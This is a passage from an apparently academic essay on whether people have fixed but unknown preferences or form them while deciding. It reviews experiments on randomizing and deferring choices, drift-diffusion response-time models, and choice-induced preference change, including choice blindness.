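Enke, Graeber and Ryan Oprea later used the measure to study choices between earlier and later payments, in *Complexity and Time* (2025). They found that familiar anomalies in these choices also appear when people value immediate payments that shrink by a stated percentage several times over. Anyone could calculate the correct value of such a payment, so the result shows, like the experiments with lines, that noise around a definite value can produce these patterns. It doesn't show that people have a definite value in mind when they weigh a real delay.

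Another economist, Qiu (2019), starts from the opposite assumption. In *Indecisiveness*, he models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them, and suggests that the model could explain how often people choose each option. In both approaches, the researcher interprets the data with a model that already assumes whether a prior value exists.

### Handing the choice to a coin

People can also show doubt by letting chance decide. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked people to choose between bets on two urns. One urn held red and black balls in known proportions, and the other held them in unknown proportions. Over 21 choices, the chance of winning with the first urn fell from 100 percent to zero, while the second urn stayed the same. Each time, people could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random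 device chose for them.

Someone who acts on a single estimate should use the device at most once. If she thinks the unknown urn gives her a 41 percent chance, she should choose the known urn when it offers 45 percent and the unknown urn when the known one offers 40 percent. But if she regards every chance from 33 to 47 percent as permissible, in Levi's sense, she can't rank the urns when the known one offers 35, 40 or 45 percent, and she may leave all three choices to the device.

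| Alternative to the urn with known odds | Used the device more than once |
|---|---|
| Unknown urn with a prize of €15 | 48% |
| Sure payment of €7.50 | 10% |
| Unknown urn with a prize of €20 | about 60% |

These percentages exclude participants who made plainly inferior choices at the ends of the list (20 of 55 in the first experiment). When the prize on the unknown urn was raised, participants' use of the device also shifted toward rows where the known urn offered better odds, as would be expected if they considered a range of probabilities permissible.

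The results are evidence against the view that people act on a single estimate, but they don't rule out that people have a definite degree of belief and distrust their own guess at it. They also concern beliefs more than tastes. When the alternative was a sure payment, people could be unsure only of their attitude to risk, and few used the device repeatedly. Nielsen and Rigotti, in contrast, found almost as much skipping when people knew the odds as when they didn't.

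It also contrasts with the price lists. Cubitt and colleagues note that imprecision intervals in two earlier studies covered 21 to 28 percent of the possible range, which would be four to six rows of a 21-row list. If people facing the sure payment had similar doubts, most of them made the doubtful choices themselves. Some may have rejected the device because it was labeled "indifferent", which an undecided person may not be. Counting those who hand over the choice will therefore miss many who are unsure.

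The people who randomize may also include some who have a preference but don't want to be responsible for acting on it. Cettolin and Riedl point out that people like to be able to justify their choices, which is hard when they can't rank the options, and that randomizing means they don't have to. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up in which Cettolin and Riedl charged a small price for randomizing. Of the people who had randomized repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl attribute incomplete preferences to the first group and a taste for randomization to the second. But a person with an unknown preference also has little reason to pay, since flipping a coin won't help her find out what she prefers, and a person with no preference might gladly pay to avoid choosing.

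In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a mechanism to separate indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences as reasons for randomizing. They found many choices that even flexible models of complete preferences couldn't explain. This is stronger evidence of incomplete preferences than counting how often people choose a coin toss, because it allows for people who like to hedge. But such models normally assume that people act on their preferences. Someone who has complete preferences but can't tell what they are may also make choices that these models can't explain.

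### Paying to wait

A person who can't decide may prefer to put the choice off. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people commit at once to a lottery or a sum of money, or keep both options open for a week in exchange for slightly smaller prizes. Anyone who preferred one option, or found the two equally good, should therefore have committed. Danan and Ziegelmeyer took a choice to wait as a sign of incompleteness and concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. Cettolin and Riedl object that this conclusion also assumes that people with incomplete preferences value flexibility.

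A defender of the ignorance reading could draw the opposite conclusion. People seldom pay for time unless they expect to gain from it, so those who pay to wait must think there is something to find out. Suppose the woman must choose between the mug and $6, and thinks her price is equally likely to be $5 or $7. If she chooses now, the mug is worth $6 to her on average, the same as the cash. A week's thought that revealed her price would let her take the mug if it was worth $7 to her and the cash otherwise. She would expect to gain 50 cents by waiting, so she should pay up to that amount to wait.

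But as with Alice's first Uber ride, the sum is the same if she expects to form a price of $5 or $7 during the week. She will live with or without the mug afterwards, so she has a reason to want a choice that fits the preference she ends up with, unless she expects to grow fond of whatever she takes. Her willingness to pay shows that she expects to be better able to choose later, but it doesn't show why.

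Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments that seem to test whether people wait for information. People chose from menus of two to five headsets, and one group could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide later for a small fee. They could try out the headsets before deciding in the first experiment, but learned nothing new in the second. Across both experiments, 35 percent of this group deferred at least once. On average, people deferred on 3.8 of the 26 menus in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain.

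If people had been paying mainly to find out about the headsets, we would expect fewer to wait in the second experiment. But the prices had also changed. In the first experiment, deferring cost £1 and changing an earlier choice cost £4, so a person who would certainly act on any change of mind should defer if the chance of changing her mind was above 1/4. In the second, the costs were 50 pence and £6, so she should defer if the chance was above 1/12. The new prices may have offset the lack of information. Even without new information, a person might also discover her preference by thinking, or form one.

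The first experiment also included menus with a single headset, where people had nothing to compare and would still have to take the headset later if they deferred. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded the 58 people who deferred on at least one of these menus, leaving 86 in the group that could defer. Some of the 58 may have misunderstood the task or wanted to put off deciding anything. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences, and they cite Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values.

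Other experiments support the idea that people wait for reasons besides learning. In *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, people were more likely to put off important decisions even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. Importance had this effect whether or not the options were in conflict, though not when one option was clearly better. *Weighing waiting* (2007) describes earlier work in which people delayed even though they knew from the start that their favored option had a drawback. People who were less confident in their initial preference were more likely to wait.

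An experimenter could separate some of these motives by varying what people do while they wait. He could sell some people a quiet hour to think and others an hour filled with arithmetic. Those who would pay for either hour probably want to put off choosing, while those who would pay only for the quiet one want to think. He could also offer a reliable forecast of what each person would choose after thinking. People who believe that thinking will only uncover their preference should be happy to buy the forecast and save the hour, but those who believe the matter is still up to them may see no point in a forecast of their own decision. These purchases would show only what people believe about their own minds, and those beliefs could be wrong.

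## Response times and other traces of deciding

Experimenters can also study how people decide without relying on what they believe about their own minds. The simplest measure is how long a choice takes. People choose quickly when they like one option much more than the other and slowly when they like the two about equally. Psychologists commonly explain this with the drift-diffusion model, which they first used for judgments about sights and sounds.

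### A running total and a boundary

Suppose the woman chooses between the mug and $6 by keeping a running total, *Z*, of the evidence in favor of the mug. It starts at zero, and evidence for the money lowers it. After *t* seconds:

*Z*(*t*) = *δt* + noise.

The drift, *δ*, is the difference in utility between the mug and the money. The noise is a random walk whose size is *α*. She takes the mug as soon as the total rises to a boundary, *b*, or the money as soon as it falls to −*b*. The drift pushes the total toward the better option's boundary, but the noise sometimes carries it to the other one first.

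Let *b* be 2 and *α* be 1. If the mug is better by 1, she chooses it 88 percent of the time and takes 1.5 seconds on average. If it is better by only 0.2, she chooses it 60 percent of the time and takes 2 seconds on average. The same mechanism explains why close choices are both slower and less consistent.

In this classical version, however, the time she takes over a given pair is unrelated to whether she chooses the better option. When the total reaches a boundary, the odds that it is the right one are:

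exp(*δb*/*α*²) to 1.

The formula doesn't include time, so if the mug is better by 1, the odds that she picks it are about 7 to 1 whether she takes half a second or ten seconds. In many experiments, though, slower choices are more often wrong.

### Paying for time to learn

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain this pattern with a person who doesn't know how much she would like either option and pays for the time she spends finding out. Before she starts, she regards the two utilities as independent draws from normal distributions with variance *σ*². She then receives a noisy signal of each utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and pays a cost *c* for every second. If she expects to like the options equally at the outset, her estimate of the difference after *t* seconds is:

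estimate = (*Z*/*α*²) / (1/*σ*² + *t*/*α*²).

When *α* and *σ* are both 1, this equals *Z*/(1 + *t*), so a total of 2 gives an estimated difference of 1 after one second and 0.2 after nine seconds.

She should stop when the estimated difference is large enough, and what counts as large enough shrinks toward zero as time passes. The more she has already learned, the less another second is likely to change her mind. A long spell of indecision also suggests that the options are about equally good, so that little depends on getting the choice right. For long decisions, the best boundary for the total is approximately:

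*b*(*t*) = 1 / [2*c*(1/*σ*² + *t*/*α*²)].

If each second reduces her payoff by 0.1, this boundary is 5/(1 + *t*). When one option is in fact better by 1, her chance of choosing it depends on when she stops.

| Time of choice | Boundary | Chance that she takes the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 | 92% |
| 4 seconds | 1.0 | 73% |
| 9 seconds | 0.5 | 62% |

The classical model, by contrast, suits someone who knows exactly how much better one option is but not which option is better. It would be odd to know this about a mug. Someone who did would have no reason, after ten undecided seconds, to think the difference is small, so she would go on as if she had just begun.

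The best boundary can rise for a while before it falls, so accuracy on a single pair need not decline steadily with decision time. But if a person's initial beliefs are correct, her slower choices will be no more accurate than her faster ones on average over many pairs. This is because easy pairs give clear signals, so she decides them quickly.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on data from 39 people who had gone three hours without eating, rated 70 foods, and then chose between pairs of them. For all but three people, a falling boundary fit significantly better than a constant one. The more direct evidence is weaker, because only 12 people took significantly different amounts of time over right and wrong choices. All 12 were faster when they were right.

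*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), an earlier version of the same paper, points out that a researcher may not know which food a person really prefers. Fudenberg and colleagues count a choice as right if the person chose the food she had rated higher. Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, avoided the problem by using screens of moving dots. Some dots drifted left, some right, and the rest moved at random, and people earned more if more dots were moving in the direction they picked. A falling boundary fit best for 21 of 23 people, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point with each extra second people took. But a constant boundary predicted average times and accuracy almost as well, and did worse mainly because it predicted too many very slow choices. Bhui also notes that the most comprehensive analysis of earlier perceptual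 experiments had mostly favored constant boundaries.

The falling boundary also depends on the assumption that every second of deliberation carries the same penalty. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the penalty can vary freely over time, any boundary is optimal for some pattern of penalties. These tests also compare someone learning which option is better with someone learning both which is better and by how much. Both people have an unknown preference, so the results favor one account of ignorance over another but don't show whether a preference is unknown or missing.

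### What the running total could be

The choices and response times don't show that the signals are about a utility that already exists. Suppose the woman has no preference between the mug and $6. She thinks of the mug's pleasant weight, then of her full cupboard, then of what she could buy for $6. Each thought moves her toward one option, and she chooses when the running total of these moves reaches a boundary that falls as she grows impatient. The mathematics can be exactly the same as if she were discovering an existing utility, but here the total only records how her thoughts have gone so far.

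We can construct the match, as with Anna and Bea. Each Anna has a fixed difference in utility, *δ*, that she doesn't know. Bea has no such difference, but at every moment her total drifts at a rate equal to the estimate of *δ* that an Anna with the same total would have at that time. With the numbers above, the rate is *Z*/(1 + *t*), so once Bea leans toward the mug, her next thoughts tend to favor it too. If Annas and Beas use the same boundary, a large group of Beas will make the same choices after the same delays as a large group of Annas.

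If this Bea started from zero every time she faced a pair, she would take each option half the time, but people mostly choose foods they rated higher. A more plausible settler has some lasting tendency, perhaps because memories that favor the mug come to her more easily. Her drift would then be the same on every occasion, and *δ* would measure her tendency.

If that tendency is strong, she will take the mug in nearly every rerun, and both readings can agree that the tendency is a preference for the mug. If it is weak, she might take the mug in 60 reruns out of 100 and the money in the other 40. Those 40 choices are mistakes about what she prefers on the ignorance reading, but on the indeterminacy reading they are just the other way her deliberation could go, as tails is for a coin weighted toward heads.

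The finding about speed and accuracy holds either way. The 2015 paper counts the option a person takes more often as the right one, and the published version would do the same where there are no ratings. Neither measure requires a true utility. Without the word "right", the finding is that slow choices agree less often with a person's earlier ratings or with her usual choices. A person forming a preference could easily produce this pattern. When her thoughts all favor one food, she decides sooner and chooses as she did before, but when they conflict, she takes longer and could choose either.

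### One slow choice

Suppose the woman takes the mug over $3 in one second, but needs eight seconds before she takes it over $6.

On the ignorance reading, her price might be $6.20, which makes the mug worth 20 cents more to her than the money. Her signals hardly favor either option, so their total stays near zero while the boundary comes down. After eight seconds she concludes that the options are about equally good and takes the one slightly ahead. With the same cost and noise as in the table, a choice at that moment has a 53 percent chance of being right. If she had taken the money, she would have lost 20 cents' worth of satisfaction without knowing it.

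If she has no price, she spends the eight seconds weighing the mug's charm against the cupboard and the cash, and nothing in her attitudes determines how much each should count. She stops because she is tired of the question. She now prefers the mug, but if she had thought of the cupboard later or more vividly, she might have settled on the money without making an error.

A quick choice can be just as ambiguous. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that a person who values their time should decide fast both when a problem is very simple and when it is so complex that thinking isn't worth the time. If the woman doubts that thinking will help, she may take the mug at once, whether she has a price she can't find or has no price at all.

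Gonçalves proposes another way to measure difficulty: pay people an extra cent for choosing one of the options. The cent should change more choices in a harder problem. This could help distinguish the two readings. If the woman's best estimate of an unknown price is exactly $6, one more cent should be enough to make her take the money. If she has no price anywhere near $6, the mug and $6.01 are still unranked, just as Chang's slightly better tea was still no better than the coffee. But a woman without a price might treat the cent as a reason to stop thinking, and a learner whose impressions vary by a dollar or more would seldom be close enough to a tie for a cent to matter.

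### Recovering a preference from choices and times

Response times are also useful to economists who already assume that a preference exists. Suppose someone chooses a mug over a scarf on 70 percent of occasions, when the mug seems better to her by $1, and chooses the scarf on the other 30 percent, when it seems better by $3. On average, the scarf seems better by 20 cents. In a random utility model that adds noise to a fixed utility, the scarf would then have the higher utility, although she usually takes the mug. Economists normally rule this out by assuming that the noise has a particular shape, which they can't observe.

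Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, show that response times can take the place of that assumption. They suppose that the larger the difference a person perceives on a given occasion, the faster she chooses. In the example, she would take the scarf noticeably faster than the mug. If she doesn't, the noise can't be lopsided in this way. Their condition for concluding that the mug has at least as high a utility is that, for every time *t*:

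P(she has taken the mug by time *t*) ≥ P(she has taken the scarf by time *t*).

The condition works because a choice made before a given time must come from a perceived difference above a given size. If the condition holds at every *t*, then for every size, differences above that size favor the mug at least as often as they favor the scarf. The average difference therefore can't favor the scarf. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the standard random utility and drift-diffusion models always produce data that meet the condition.

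If the noise is symmetric, response times can even show how a person ranks two things she has never had to choose between. If she is slow to choose a pen over a mug but quick to choose the same pen over a scarf, she probably prefers the mug to the scarf. Her times vary, so the comparison needs a single time for each pair. If she chooses the pen over the mug 80 percent of the time, the time to use is the one within which she made the fastest quarter of her choices of the pen. In general, that fraction is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the proportion of the time she chooses the pen.

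All of this assumes a fixed utility difference, with noise that averages to zero. The method recovers the sign of the difference without testing whether the difference exists. Suppose the woman has no price for the mug, and each time she has to choose, she settles on $5 or $7.40 with equal probability. Offered $6, she takes the money when she has settled on $5, because it seems better by $1, and the mug when she has settled on $7.40, because it seems better by $1.40. She takes the mug a little faster, so the data meet the condition, and an analyst will conclude that she prefers the mug to $6. Her two prices average $6.20, but she never settles on that price.

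Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow the fixed part of utility to be the average preference of a population, which may not be the preference of anyone in it. Similarly, an average of one person's preferences across occasions may not match what they preferred on any of them.

Slowness doesn't show that a preference is unknown, either. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention, a 1967 experiment found that people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Everyone in such an experiment knows which number is larger. A woman who knew that her price was $6.20 might still take longer to compare it with $6 than with $3.

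### The path of the hand

Two decisions can take equally long but unfold differently, and response times don't show the difference. Adamo and Coricelli, whose 49 students were less likely to switch lotteries when repeats were consecutive than when they were spaced out, also recorded the path of the mouse on every trial. When a student clicked a button at the bottom of the screen, two lotteries appeared in the upper corners, and she had to start moving the mouse within half a second. The researchers measured the area between her path and a straight line to the lottery she chose. A large area suggests that she was drawn toward the other lottery while she was moving.

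When repeats were far apart, students chose faster on later repeats, but their paths stayed as curved as before. When the repeats were consecutive and announced, the first path was curved and the next two were much straighter. This fits the idea that the students planned all three answers during the first one and then carried out the plan.

Twelve of Adamo and Coricelli's students seem to have made plain errors. They were inconsistent even on pairs where one lottery was better whatever happened. When repeats were spaced, their paths were more erratic on trials where they switched, and they averaged 3.6 switches, compared with 1.1 when repeats were consecutive. The other students averaged about 2.3 switches in both conditions, and with spaced repeats their paths were no more curved when they switched than when they didn't. The researchers infer that the other students were deliberately balancing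 their choices even across distant repeats.

That inference is weak for distant repeats. Nobody had told the students that pairs would return, and balancing would require them to remember their earlier choices. Noise can also produce switches without extra conflict. In the classical drift-diffusion model, a person takes just as long on average to reach the wrong boundary as the right one, so a switch needn't take any longer than a consistent choice. Adamo and Coricelli compared a simple noise model with a simple model of deliberate randomizing and found the result inconclusive.

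The experiment helps to separate mistakes from planned variation, especially when the repeats are consecutive, but it can't show why somebody plans to vary her answers. Students who were hedging, compromising or trying to avoid regret could all hesitate over the first choice and then make the next two quickly. Adamo and Coricelli list separating these motives as a task for later experiments.

### Looking up a value or working one out

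People judging moving dots get their evidence from the screen, but people choosing between two familiar snacks must supply it themselves. If they simply looked up stored values, this might support the idea that the preference was there all along. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) scanned 30 young adults who chose between snacks and, in a separate task, judged whether a cloud of dots was more blue or more yellow. Activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need for remembering events and imagining future ones, rose with decision time, and did so more for snacks than for dots.

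They then tested six people with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas. The patients judged colors as fast and as accurately as 14 healthy people of similar age and education. But they took almost twice as long to choose between snacks, and their choices matched their own earlier ratings less often.

Bakkour and colleagues think people use memory and imagination to construct values while they compare the snacks, and that the patients kept trying to do this and failed. The researchers doubt that the hippocampus merely retrieves a stored value for each snack. Earlier research suggests that people can learn simple links between objects and values without the hippocampus, and retrieval alone wouldn't explain why close choices take longer. The patients still tended to choose the snacks they had rated higher, so they must have relied on some coarser sense of value.

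It isn't clear whether people add up what comes to mind, as the drift-diffusion model assumes they do. Bakkour and colleagues think it at least as likely that each thought produces a fresh judgment, and that a person decides once a judgment is compelling enough. The drift-diffusion model fits such a process so well that researchers couldn't use choices and response times to tell the two processes apart.

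In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same 30 people's choices. Each person had said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, with each snack appearing seven times. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64 percent of the time. When the same pair came up twice, they were more likely to repeat their choice if the two occasions were close together.

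The researchers tried a simple rule that raises a snack's value whenever the person takes it and lowers it by the same amount whenever she rejects it. A change of about 18 cents per choice fit best. The updated values predicted both later choices and response times better than the stated prices did, although the researchers hadn't used response times to calculate the updated values.

The rule worked better on the choices in their true order than in reverse. If the snacks had fixed values that people had merely reported badly, the rule might still have helped by correcting the reports, but it should have worked equally well in either order. The same test succeeded on another group's data but failed on a further set, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

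These results are fairly good evidence that the values people act on change during a session, but much weaker evidence against a fixed preference that people don't know. Someone learning a fixed preference would also change her estimates, and those made close together would be more alike. Zylberberg and colleagues reproduce their findings with a drift-diffusion model in which successive impressions of a snack resemble each other, even from one choice to the next. In that model the impressions still vary around the price the person first stated, so a fixed value could underlie the changes. They say they can't tell whether a value changes while a person is deliberating or after she has chosen.

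One of their examples fits both readings. They write that seeing French fries may make us aware that we crave something salty, and that saltiness may then matter in later choices too. The fries may have revealed an existing craving, or the sight of them may have made saltiness matter more than before.

The two studies suggest that people build a value rather than look one up. But a person can also work out an answer that was already fixed. Most people have to calculate 17 times 24, yet they discover that the answer is 408 rather than decide it. As with the routes of reflection, the question is whether the woman's memories and concerns could have led her to different prices.

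An experimenter could look for this by controlling what people think about. Bakkour and colleagues suggest guiding people toward particular features of a food, such as saltiness. Half the people could start with saltiness and half with healthiness, and everyone could then go through the same complete list of features. As with the random pushes for Anna and Bea, the result would favor an unknown preference if the effect of the starting feature faded by the end of the list, and a missing preference if it lasted, with the same exceptions.

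## Whether choosing reveals a preference or creates one

Choosing an option might itself make a person prefer it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, let them choose between two they had rated about the same, and then had them rate everything again. On average, people rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists have repeated this free-choice experiment many times, and they call the result the spreading of alternatives.

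According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, anyone who turns down an attractive item has a reason to regret it, and she can ease this discomfort by liking that item less and the one she took more. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people instead work out what they like partly by observing what they do, much as they would with a stranger. If Festinger is right, choosing changes what a person prefers. Bem's theory allows that she already had the preference and is only now working it out.

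### Spreading without any change

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's liking for each of many art prints is fixed at either 6 or 8, and both are equally common. Each of her ratings is equally likely to be a point too high or a point too low. She gives two prints a 7. Each could be a 6 she overrated or an 8 she underrated, which makes four equally likely cases. She then takes the print she really likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally.

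| Real liking for the two prints | Liking for the one she takes | Liking for the one she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 and 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6.5 |

When she rates the prints again, her errors cancel on average, so the chosen print gets 7.5 and the rejected one 6.5. The ratings have moved a point apart, but how much she likes each print hasn't changed. If she chose her favorite only three times in four when she had one, the gap would be half a point. If her choices were unrelated to her liking, there would be no gap.

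Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated. The example doesn't depend on the theorem, however, and simulations give the same result. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people who rated 80 items with fixed true values and found clear spreading. The results also matched patterns that psychologists had taken as support for Festinger's dissonance theory. Hard choices produced much more spreading than easy ones. After a choice between two attractive items, mostly the rejected item's rating fell, and after a choice between two unattractive items, mostly the chosen item's rating rose.

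Chen and Risen found the problem in choices as well as ratings. In an earlier experiment, four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally. When they were then offered the rejected sticker and the third one, they took the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time, as if turning it down had made it less appealing. But children whose preferences never changed would do about the same. A child who takes sticker A over B probably ranks the three stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. B comes ahead of C in only one of these orders, so we should expect the child to take B over C about a third of the time.

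### Ranking twice before choosing

To measure how much spreading comes from choice alone, Chen and Risen had some people rank everything twice before they chose. Eighty students ranked 15 postcards of paintings, and the critical choice was between the ones they had first put in 7th and 9th place. Among students who chose between the two rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places further apart. Among those who chose only after the second ranking, the prints had already moved 1.75 places apart. Chance could easily explain this difference. In a second study, 100 students made just one choice between the rankings and one after them, and the experimenters told them they would receive each print they chose. The prints moved 1.94 places apart when the choice came between the rankings and 0.94 places when it came after them, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

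Researchers who combined the results of controlled experiments have found that choosing affects preferences. Izuma and Murayama combined Chen and Risen's two studies with two by other researchers and estimated the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of experiments without the controls. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 controlled studies, with 2,191 people in total, and estimated the effect at 0.40 (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that unpublished failures had inflated the estimate. If two groups differ by 0.40 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group will score above a random member of the lower one about 61 percent of the time.

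This is good evidence that choosing changes how people rate things, but it doesn't show that the choice created a preference. A student who has to choose between two prints looks at them side by side, perhaps for the first time, and may notice that one of them bores her. Students who rank twice before choosing don't make that comparison until after both rankings. The extra spreading could therefore come from students learning about a taste they already had.

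The spreading that came before the choice is ambiguous too. It fits a fixed preference that people report with errors, but it also fits a preference that changed between the two rankings. If a student chose by her latest liking, the print she was going to choose would already have risen by the second ranking. Chen and Risen try to rule out this second explanation. If rankings exactly recorded a changing preference, the first ranking would not help predict the choice once the second was known, but they report that it did.

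Their own figures don't support this. In the first study, 31 of the 40 students who ranked the prints twice before choosing kept the same one ahead, and 28 of them chose it. The other nine reversed the order, and eight of them chose the print they ranked higher the second time. Students thus followed their latest ranking about 90 percent of the time, whether or not it agreed with the earlier one. Nine people are too few to settle the matter, but the result gives no reason to think that students had a fixed taste and reported it inconsistently, rather than a leaning that changed. A changing leaning could belong to either Anna, who is learning what she prefers, or Bea, who is still settling on a preference.

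### Choices that people only thought they had made

A person can't reveal a preference or compare the options when she chooses without knowing what they are. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, used a cover story to create such choices. People first rated how happy they would be to vacation at each of 80 destinations. The researchers then told them that pairs of destination names would flash on the screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to choose anyway. The screen actually showed only strings of symbols, for two milliseconds. After each person pressed the left or right button, two destinations appeared, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one she had supposedly chosen.

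The 21 participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations with stars, while their ratings of the others stayed the same. When a computer openly chose for 39 other people, their ratings did not change for either kind. The effect was small. The rise for the chosen destinations was significant on its own, but the difference between chosen and rejected destinations was not quite significant. All the choices were hypothetical.

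Swapping the options after a real choice has much larger effects. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two coworkers showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. Most of the time people didn't notice, and they explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

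Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether the effect outlasts the trick. Each of 40 people saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenters swapped the faces in three of them. People noticed about a third of the swaps, counting those they mentioned only when questioned at the end. Later in the session, everyone chose from the same pairs again.

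| What happened after the first choice | Chose the same face the second time |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93% |
| Swap that the person noticed | 83% |
| Swap that the person missed | 44% |

Extra time spent looking at the swapped face can't fully explain why people came to like it. In a second experiment, the researchers gave 20 people the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. These people returned to their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people who had experienced the trick.

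People who missed a swap went back to their original face 44 percent of the time. If believing they had chosen the swapped face were enough to create a preference for it, they should have stuck with it as reliably as others stuck with a real choice, and gone back only about 7 percent of the time. Whatever had led them to the original face was still having an effect. It could have been a preference they didn't know they had, or a lasting tendency too weak to count as a preference.

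The 93 percent consistency doesn't show that people had a preference before they first chose. Johansson and colleagues remark that such consistency looks like the mark of a strong and lasting preference, which makes the success of the trick puzzling. But people who repeated a choice had already made it once, and on these trials had explained it too, so they might have settled on a preference the first time and kept to it. To find out whether the first choice came from an existing preference, we would need to rerun that choice.

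### False evidence about a fixed taste

Defenders of the ignorance reading can reply to all of these experiments that if people learn their tastes by observing their choices, an experimenter who deceives them about what they chose has given them false evidence. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, suggest that people do infer their preferences this way, even from invalid evidence. In one of their examples, shoppers chose between jams, experimenters secretly switched the jams, and the shoppers then justified the one they hadn't chosen.

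Suppose a woman has a preference between Greece and Thailand but doesn't know what it is. If she sees a star above Greece and mistakes it for her own hunch, she should think it more likely that she prefers Greece, as Anna did after a signal for A. She should then rate Greece higher, even though the star has nothing to do with her tastes.

This also explains why the computer's choices had no effect. A computer's random pick is no evidence of what a learner likes, so she wouldn't respond to it either, and the result doesn't show that choosing for oneself creates a preference. Sharot and colleagues offer this interpretation alongside dissonance. Johansson and colleagues prefer self-perception to dissonance as an explanation of choice blindness, partly because of separate measurements of people's pupils. Pupils widen with surprise, and they did so when people noticed a swap but not when they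 missed one. This suggests that people who missed a swap felt no conflict and so had no discomfort to relieve.

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing changes preferences when people know that their choice carried no information. They used paid choices and no deception. One of their lotteries paid £4.70 with a 32 percent chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some people first saw lotteries like this one next to a plainly worse alternative, and so chose them, while others saw them next to a plainly better alternative and rejected them. Everyone then chose between each lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. Among the 586 people who had never taken an inferior lottery, those who had earlier chosen the eight original lotteries took them again 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them took them 6.02 times.

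A learner who understood that her first choices were no evidence about the later ones would behave like this. So would a settler, because taking £4.70 over £4.50 at the same odds doesn't require her to make up her mind about anything. A choice without a conflict should cause no dissonance either. The experiment counts against the idea that any act of choosing makes people like what they chose, but it doesn't test a choice that forces someone to settle.

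A better test would use a choice that a person commits to while knowing it has nothing to do with her tastes. Sharot and colleagues think people probably become more attached to an option even when they pick it by flipping a coin or sticking a pin in a map. If they are right, false evidence can't explain the attachment, because someone who flips a coin knows the result doesn't reveal what she likes. This would show that committing to an option can make people more attached to it without telling them anything about their tastes. It wouldn't show that they had no preference beforehand, since a commitment might also override one.

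### Whether experience undoes the change

The two readings also predict different outcomes once people experience the options. If the woman has a fixed taste for Thailand and a star misled her about it, visiting both countries should gradually correct her, as later signals corrected the Annas after a random push. If the star led her to form a preference for Greece, the visits may not undo it.

People in the choice blindness experiment rated the faces twice. Right after an ordinary choice, they rated the chosen face 1.49 points above the rejected one. After a swap, they rated their original choice 0.35 points below the other face, so the swap had moved the difference by 1.84 points. By the end of the session, when they had seen the faces again and rated them one at a time, they put their original choice 1.2 points ahead after an ordinary choice and 0.2 points ahead after a swap. The effect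 of the swap had shrunk by almost half, to 1.0 point. This looks more like people returning to a preference they already had than forming a new one, but they gave the early ratings with the pair still in front of them, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Two measurements also can't show whether the effect would have kept shrinking or leveled off.

Evidence over longer periods is scarce. Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that changes after choosing could still be present three years later. Participants made some choices on the first day. For comparison, they made others three years later, after rating everything again. Izuma and Murayama doubt this comparison was adequate, because the later choices may have been more or less noisy than the first ones. They also note that the study reported no significant difference between the two conditions after three years.

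Smells may be a better case, because people can experience them again in the laboratory. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, people decided before each trial whether to pay for it, without knowing which odor came next. They had enough money for exactly half the trials. They found odors more pleasant when they had paid, and still did a week later. Smelling the odors again apparently didn't correct the earlier impression. But Johansson and colleagues point out that these people weren't choosing between two odors, and attribute the result to a tendency to value whatever has cost us something.

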